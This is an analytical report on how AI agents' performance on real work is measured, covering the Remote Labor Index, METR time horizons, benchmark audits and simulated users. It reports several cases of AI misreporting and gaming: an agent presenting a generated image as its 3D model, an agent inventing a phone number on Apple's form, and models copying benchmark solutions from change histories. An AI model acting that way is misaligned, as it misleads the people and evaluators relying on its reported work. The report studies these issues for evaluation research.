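The projects in the Remote Labor Index are jobs that 358 freelancers on Upwork had already completed. They cover 23 fields and were together worth more than $144,000, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest results. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

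When the index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. Fable 5's first published score, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

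Part of the rise from 2.5% came from the set-up rather than from better models. To avoid understating the models' abilities, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a job needed one. A second copy of the agent also played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two models had $50 each, though Fable 5's tokens also cost more. The low success rates are more convincing because the models worked under these conditions.

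The instructions are real client briefs, which specify what to deliver but leave many choices open. In one project, the agent has to make an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, and the only file it receives is the voiceover. Another client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked amateurish up close.

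Automatic judges don't yet replace people here. The Center built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, while human judges put them at 6.3% and 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which was supposed to show its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the actual model was a misshapen block. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file or have a record of how the agent made the picture.

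The automatic judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it would have been reasonable to use it for choosing between them, though it would have been very unreliable for deciding how much freelance work they could take over.

### Epoch's own work

Epoch tested whether models could do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help. This is much more context than a benchmark question supplies, though a new employee could also ask a colleague.

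Epoch scored the models' work against the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. All the tasks still counted as failures, because Epoch would have rejected the same work from an employee or asked for changes.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it put in so much information that the chart was hard to read. In Astra's experiment with the low token limit, the code ran but the conclusion made no sense.

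Newer models improved on the general benchmarks. In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of overall ability. None met Epoch's standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops each task once models can do it will always contain only tasks they fail. Such a test is useful for finding out what models still can't do, but its score doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do.

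### How large the errors are

Most benchmarks record how often a model is wrong but not by how much. Perrett and colleagues measured both using a 2016 statistics competition. Contestants wrote a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 sets of artificial data. They had detailed instructions but couldn't see the data. The organisers had generated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects.

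Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, and had it write 20 separate programs. For each dataset, they divided the error by the standard deviation of the outcome to get e. A program's typical error was then

E = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₇₇₀₀²) / 7,700]

Three of the 20 programs crashed. Eight did about as well as middling entries in the original competition, though none matched the best human ones. Five went badly wrong, with typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,570, 112 billion and 219 billion on a scale where a treatment effect of 0.8 is already large. These errors came from small mistakes in reasoning, such as giving extra weight to the least reliable observations.

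The largest numbers are less informative than they look, because squaring the errors lets a few extreme ones dominate. If a program were right about every dataset but one, its typical error would be √7,700, or about 88, times its average error. For the two worst programs the ratios are about 83 and 64, so nearly all of their error may come from one or two of the 7,700 datasets, though large errors in opposite directions could also produce such ratios. Errors in only one or two datasets would barely have changed the score on a test that marked each dataset right or wrong.

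Any statistician who saw an estimate in the billions would notice the error, but an error of half a standard deviation might reach a published report. Someone could also discard most wild estimates by running several of the programs and taking the median result, since only 5 of the 17 working programs were badly wrong.

Perrett and colleagues also conclude that the human experts were more consistent, which is harder to establish. The human entries came from nine teams that had chosen to compete, each with its own method. Nobody asked one team to write 20 programs from scratch, so the study compares variation within one model with variation between experts. The model's variation still matters to anyone who uses a single attempt without checking it, because 8 of the 20 programs crashed or went badly wrong.

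### Why the success rates differ

The results run from 15.8% to 95.5%, partly because "success" means different things.

| Test | Result | Who or what judges | What counts as success | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5%, Claude Fable 5 | Hidden tests | Passing every test | Problem description and existing code, sometimes missing details that the tests require |
| METR's review of SWE-bench code | About 21% before adjustment, average of five older models | Project maintainers | Ready to accept as it stands | The same |
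| GDPval | 74.9%, GPT-5.2 | Trained reviewers | At least as good as a professional's work | Well-defined tasks, in the view of Brand and Burnham |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 | Human evaluators | At least as good as a professional's work | A client's brief and files |
| Epoch's work tasks | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Epoch | Share of requirements met | About what a new employee would get |

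Epoch's 65% would be much lower if it counted only work that met every requirement. By the same formula as for chained steps, a model that met each of ten requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but steady progress on the parts of a job could still produce a long run of failures followed by a rapid rise in finished work.

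GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Differences in the work probably explain most of the gap. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation and audio, and an agent often has to operate graphical software, which models are still bad at. Lenient marking by a program or a lower standard can't explain the gap, because in both tests human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. GPT-5.2 was also tested on the Remote Labor Index before the Center improved its set-up, but even with the improvements Fable 5 reached only 15.8%.

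On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

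## Whether messier tasks change the measured rate of progress

A gap measured at one date, like the one between GPT-5.2's scores on GDPval and on the Remote Labor Index, doesn't show how fast performance on the harder kind of work is improving. It may be rising just as fast but a year or two behind, or it may be falling further behind with each new model. Which of these is true matters little for choosing a model today, but a lot for forecasting.

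### A fixed delay or a growing one

Percentages are an awkward unit for this question, because a model that scores 95% has only five points left to gain. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. If a model succeeds with probability p, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. Suppose that a model's log-odds on clean tasks start at 0 and rise by r a year, and that messiness subtracts a fixed amount m. After t years, the log-odds are

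clean tasks: r × t

messy tasks: r × t − m

Suppose the log-odds of success on clean tasks rise by r a year, and messiness lowers them by a fixed amount m. Models then reach any given success rate on messy tasks m / r years later than on clean ones, and the log-odds rise at the same rate on both. If the penalty instead grows by g a year, the log-odds on messy tasks rise by r − g a year, and the delay keeps getting longer.

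The table gives an invented case with r = 1 and a starting penalty of 1. In the last column, the penalty grows by 0.5 a year.

| Year | Clean tasks | Messy tasks, fixed penalty | Messy tasks, growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 62% |

With the fixed penalty, messy tasks are always exactly one year behind. The gap in scores still shrinks from 23 points to 7, because scores on the clean tasks are approaching the maximum. So when scores on a messy benchmark catch up with those on a clean one, that alone is weak evidence that models have become better at handling messiness. With the growing penalty, the delay lengthens from one year to two and a half.

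These cases would be hard to tell apart early on. After a year they differ by 12 points, and a test with 100 messy tasks has a standard error of about 5 points.

Training is the most plausible reason for the penalty to grow. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's time-horizon work, points out in a METR note that anything a program can mark can become training material. A tester who wants automatic marking without overestimating real performance therefore has to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. The penalty could also shrink if developers used up the easy gains on clean tasks and put their effort into messy ones.

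### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* measured time horizons using 170 tasks that take people from 1 second to 30 hours. One short task is to pick out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds), and one long task is to speed up a program that tests financial trades (8 hours). METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the results.

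For each model, METR then fitted a curve of this form:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are 0 and the model succeeds half the time. With β = 0.6, roughly the average on METR's tasks, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

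In this formula, a fixed messiness penalty divides the horizon by a constant. When β is 0.6, a penalty of 1.2 has the same effect as doubling task length twice, so a one-hour horizon on clean tasks would be 15 minutes on messy ones. This is the multiplier Barak suggested for the "messiness tax".

A model's horizon is based on how long tasks take people. Models usually finish much sooner, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for an hour. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

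Long-range forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting level. *Measuring AI Ability* gives the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a month of full-time work would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas it would be 4.8 years later if each doubling took twice as long.

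### Sixteen kinds of mess

To find out whether messiness affects the trend, METR checked the tasks that take people a minute or more for 16 features that it expected to make real work harder than tests. Some features concern the surroundings, such as changing conditions, resources that run out or mistakes that can't be undone. Others concern the goal, such as instructions that don't fully explain the scoring or answers that the agent can't easily check. The list also includes competing against an opponent, coordinating several things in real time and facing an unfamiliar situation. It doesn't include typing errors or padding, so "messy" means something different here than in experiments on prompts.

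Each feature adds one point. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

For each extra point of messiness, models' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower than task length predicted, but success rates rose similarly on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half, and METR found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

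Equal gains in percentage points can be different gains in log-odds. A rise from 40% to 80% adds 1.8 to the log-odds, while a rise from 10% to 50% adds 2.2. If the two halves had started and finished at those levels, performance on the messier tasks would have improved slightly faster in log-odds.

This is decent evidence for a fixed delay, but only over a narrow range of messiness. The messier half was still tidy compared with writing a research paper. Both halves also consisted of tasks marked by a program, so the comparison provides little evidence about Kwa's worry that models improve faster on such tasks than on ones a program can't mark.

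The list of features is biased in the other direction, because METR chose features it thought would trouble the models of the time. METR warns that the scores may be less useful for much older or newer models. The size of the penalty in early 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to its size now.

Messiness can also affect people and models differently. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in a collection of files. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave less information about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", so o1 often searched for that phrase. It found nothing, because the file called it the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely.

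Later work on newer models hasn't found a simple rule either. In one reanalysis, GPT-5.4 rated METR's longer tasks on about 25 features, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score and whether familiar methods are enough. The reanalysis then tested whether these features explained where two Claude Opus models and two versions of GPT-5 did better or worse than their time horizons predicted. Almost none of the features made a clear difference. However, the estimates were very uncertain, and nearly all the tasks are software problems that a program can score, so the features may matter much more across a wider range of work.

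### Newcomers and maintainers

METR also tested three models, the newest being o1, on a handful of real problems from its own code. The maintainers, who knew the code well, graded the results by hand. On the problems both groups attempted, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The easiest problem for the maintainers was writing simple comments in ten files, which took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed an hour and a half, and the models failed in about 30 attempts. METR's time horizons are therefore closer to the time a skilled newcomer would need than to the time a long-time member of the project would need.

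A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, models would reach a given horizon in maintainers' time 16 to 29 months after reaching it in contractors' time. This is a large correction to the level, but it rests on only four comparisons. It provides no evidence about the trend, which would require repeating the comparisons with later models. METR had maintainers review SWE-bench code from several generations of models, but the results didn't establish that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores among leading models.

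### Which result should be the headline?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR publicised the wrong result. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and METR itself describes messiness as a way real work differs from its tests. If the messier tasks are more realistic, there is a strong case for leading with the results on them.

This seems right about the models' level of performance, and a reader who saw only the famous graph could easily have overestimated them. But 30% isn't a good estimate of success on real work either, because messier tasks also tended to be longer, and some of the failures were due to length. Nor does a single low figure contradict the trend, since success on the shorter messy tasks had risen by 40 points.

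Witkin also disputes the trend. METR had only about three human timings per task, from people it found mostly through its own contacts and paid by the hour. Solutions to some of the tasks were public, so models may have memorised them. If specialists had done the long tasks much faster but the short ones no faster, the range of task lengths would have been narrower, and the time horizon would have grown more slowly than METR reported.

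The size of that effect depends on the period measured. Suppose METR's length estimates are correct for the shortest tasks but ten times too high for the longest. A 10,000-fold rise in the horizon would become a 1,000-fold rise, which is 10 doublings instead of 13. The long-run trend would continue, with each doubling taking about nine months instead of seven. But a rise from 39 minutes to 12 hours is only about four doublings, and the same error would remove most of them. Kwa accepts that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

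ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

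### Horizons since early 2025

Progress has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, down from a historical figure of about 210 days. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

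Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought this too cautious. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

Because there are so few long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on seemingly minor choices. In a METR analysis, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 if it is assumed never to have failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, even though that would be better performance. The fitted curve has only one slope, so a few odd failures on trivial tasks make the whole curve shallower and push the 50% point further out. Removing the public tasks cuts the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very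 well on five public research problems. However, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent horizons by only 10–15%, so a few tasks with badly overestimated lengths can't account for the long horizons.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

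Models crossed the last part of the easy range, from about 9 minutes to 30, between GPT-4's November 2023 version and o1. If Fithian is right, the graph exaggerates how much models improved in that period. It doesn't exaggerate later growth in the same way, because each doubling beyond 30 minutes was harder to achieve.

### Other kinds of work

Results across different kinds of work are mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to existing benchmarks in 2025. Science questions, maths contests and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind and is consistent with a fixed delay, as in the simple model.

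Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, so it was falling further behind. METR had to use another method to measure it. One case proves little, but it is awkward that the only figures that didn't come from a benchmark showed the slowest progress.

METR notes that benchmarks may favour fast-moving fields, because designers tend to choose tasks that models will soon be able to do. It says it doesn't know whether real tasks differ from benchmarks by a constant factor or in how fast models improve on them.

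Mathematics shows that clean tasks can be very hard. A conjecture can take one sentence to state, and a program can check every line of a formal proof. Such a problem is as short, clean and separate as the one about Jay's snowballs, yet it can occupy mathematicians for decades. In 2026, AI systems solved some problems of this sort. Adding typing errors or irrelevant facts would not have made them noticeably harder. A time horizon can't measure this achievement either, because METR's method needs the time a successful person took, and no person had solved these problems.

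So success on clean tasks can reflect great ability. But mathematics also fits the idea that training widens the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in maths and coding because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use for decisions such as which research question to pursue, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. A model could therefore go from school problems to famous conjectures in a few years without improving nearly as much at choosing research questions.

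METR has begun to test this sort of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on November 20, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a current gap, and repeating the tests on later models would show whether it is growing.

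### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the pace of progress only on clean, well-specified tasks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

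Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

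The faster growth may not be a steady new trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same growth rate before and after. The unreleased models that METR saw make a single jump alone harder to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

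Even if progress on well-specified tasks has exactly doubled, progress on messy tasks may have changed by a different amount. In the simple model, doubling r from 1 to 2 while the penalty stays at 1 cuts the delay from a year to six months. But if all of the improvement came from better training on well-specified tasks, g would rise by as much as r, and messy tasks would improve no faster than before. The index scores would be the same in both cases.

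This gap in the evidence matters for judging whether Anthropic has passed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed it. METR's estimate supports that view only if progress on well-specified tasks is a fair guide to overall progress.

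### Work inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct sign of a growing penalty comes from Naam's (2026) critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

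The comparison covers only four months, and METR didn't measure the longer horizons on its own tasks. Naam's figures convert scores on one scale into horizons on another, so a slow rise in real use could mean that the conversion is wrong for the newest models. Some of the gap may also depend on whose time is used to measure the tasks. If the companies used the time their own experienced staff would take, the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 7 for OpenAI. But that wouldn't explain why the gap grew.

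## Tests redesigned to be more realistic, and what they cost

Much of the disagreement about how fast models are improving arises because people have to infer how well models will do real work from their scores on tidy tasks. More realistic tests would leave less to infer. Researchers have tried making altered copies of existing test items, taking tasks from real work, adding a user who holds back information, studying a few long projects closely, and repeating each task several times. Each of these changes makes a test more expensive, harder to repeat or harder to mark.

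### Altered copies of existing items

The correction that takes the least work is to keep the old items, write a version of each that is longer, less complete or chained to other tasks, and report the difference in score beside the original score. Many of the experiments in earlier sections used this design, but model developers rarely publish this difference with their benchmark results.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a similar design to test 15 models on two agent benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing and files, and the other was tau-bench, a simulation of customer service. The models did the tasks as written, then with five paraphrases of the instructions, with simulated tool failures, and with small changes to the tools, such as new names or date formats. For each kind of change,

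R = min(score with the change / original score, 1)

A model whose score falls from 80% to 72% gets R = 0.9. Most models still performed well when tools failed or were altered, but some were much more sensitive to paraphrasing than others.

The ratio R is convenient, but readers need the original score too, since a fall from 10% to 9% also gives 0.9. Because R can't exceed 1, gains don't offset losses, so R would average less than 1 even if paraphrasing moved scores up and down at random.

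Altered copies of a test also keep the original's errors. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% can be as large as 10 points.

### Tasks from real work

Test designers who take tasks from real work don't have to guess what makes work messy. Specific Labs licensed companies' private code for Real-SWE, its ten-task test, and scored 640 runs, in which each of eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times. The repeated attempts give a fairly good measure of how the models do on those ten tasks, but replacing a single task could change a score by up to 10 points. Outsiders also can't inspect the private code to check the marking.

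Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 developers write tasks for *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) based on open-source projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours to write. At $100 an hour, 100 tasks would cost at least $400,000.

The prompts are informal, and the model has to infer some requirements from the existing code. If a prompt reports a bug that also exists in a related place, a thorough agent should fix it in both places. Markers score each solution against a weighted list of criteria, and a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

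The eight models that Cognition compared scored 9 to 27 points lower on the new version than on the previous one. It's unclear how much of the drop is due to informal prompts, because the new tasks also require changes to 67% more files on average and there is no fully specified version of them for comparison.

### A vague request or a definite answer

Making a test more realistic often makes it harder to mark exactly. A vague request is realistic but may have several reasonable answers. Making the request precise enough for a program to check the answer helps the model by adding details that users usually leave out.

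Cognition's example of a precise prompt comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists features the agent can ignore, describes the cases the hidden tests cover, and requires an average speed-up of at least 5,000 times. A colleague would more likely write "this is too slow, can you fix it?"

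SWE-bench Pro also specifies its tasks more precisely. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), each task has a description of the problem, a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where needed, the interface that the tests use, such as the names of functions. The designers added these details because valid code often fails the tests if it uses a different interface. But the details also give the model information that a developer reporting a problem might never have written down.

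Even these additions didn't settle what counts as a correct answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which led the company to withdraw its recommendation of the test after five months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

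Some tests still required details that the prompt didn't mention, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Weak tests were the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. So even careful reviewers disagreed about which tasks were broken and why.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests or copying could explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

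One way to reduce the conflict is to leave details out of the prompt but let the model discover them. ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding test that Anthropic uses, does this. The documentation omits much of the program's behaviour, so the agent has to run the program on different inputs to see what it does. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, four leading agents spent 23–34% of their actions on this. The marking can still be exact, because the right behaviour is whatever the original program does. However, the method works only when a finished version already exists, and people who ask for a program usually don't have one.

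### Users who hold back information

Tau-bench instead gives the missing details to a simulated customer, who reveals them during the conversation. The customer might, for example, want a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, with certain constraints. The agent can search and change a database but must follow the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database is in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer any required information. The customer's opening message can therefore be vague even though the task has a definite answer. In a successor, tau²-bench, the customer can also change the shared environment.

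When a test uses a simulated customer, the score depends on how the simulator behaves. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulator may leak information, invent facts or stop too early, so that the agent no longer faces the intended task. The benchmark therefore scores the simulator separately on whether it follows its instructions. A simulator could follow them perfectly and still be unrealistic, for example by being far more patient than a real customer.

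*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tau-bench tasks and compared them with 31 user simulators, using the same GPT-5.2 agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving more information at once and cooperating when things went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of similarity to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When Zhou and colleagues gave one simulator a more realistic prompt, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

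They also found that the automatic marks often differed from the customers' own judgments. Of the conversations that the program failed, customers considered 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program's marks are therefore a poor measure of customer satisfaction, though they aren't necessarily wrong, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the company's rules forbid.

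*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller average gap between simulated and human users with an older agent, GPT-4o. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2% on 18 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design and the gap was about 5 points. On a different selection of 115 retail tasks, changing only the simulator moved the agent's success rate between 67.0% and 75.9%.

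The simulator was less accurate at particular levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Chance probably explains part of this, because each task's difficulty level was based on only five runs. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with one simulated customer can't reveal such a difference.

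The agent isn't always to blame for its lower success with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some participants may have been careless because they were paid to act out someone else's shopping problem. But real customers also misread instructions and forget things, and a customer-service agent has to cope with that.

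Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This seems a sensible compromise because it keeps most of the speed and repeatability of simulation, and the medical trial in an earlier section showed how misleading unchecked simulated users can be.

### A few long projects

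*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying a few long tasks in real settings. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the agent's logs instead of relying on a single score.

In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple's decision came ten days later, and the app is now in the store. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once after the agent lost track of its login details.

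Apple approved the app, but a pass-or-fail mark would not have shown several problems. When a form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, although it had earlier asked for help with the login details. The researchers had told it that they would judge it partly on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the store has formatting errors.

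The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setup took another eight hours of work and $50. Repeating the experiment 100 times at the same price would cost $100,000 and require Apple to review 100 breathing apps.

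A single success shows that the agent can do the job, but not how often it would. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such experiments can't reliably rank models. Other researchers can't repeat them exactly, since websites and review procedures change. Researchers must also judge whether an obstacle, such as the software crash, is unrelated to the agent's ability.

To make the results easier to interpret, Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers define the ability they are testing, rehearse the experiment, monitor the agent as it works, record every intervention, publish the logs and report the cost. With the logs, others can check the analysis even if they can't repeat the run.

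### Repeated attempts

An average score doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again at a task it has already done. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to find out. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, their consistency score is

C = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task that the agent always completes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it completes half the time contributes 0. The table compares two imaginary agents that both average 80%.

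| Agent | Consistency | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | Tasks solved in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never solves the rest | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 0.36 | over 99.9% | 33% |

The first agent is easier to rely on because its user can learn which tasks to give it. The second is better when someone can easily check the answers and try again.

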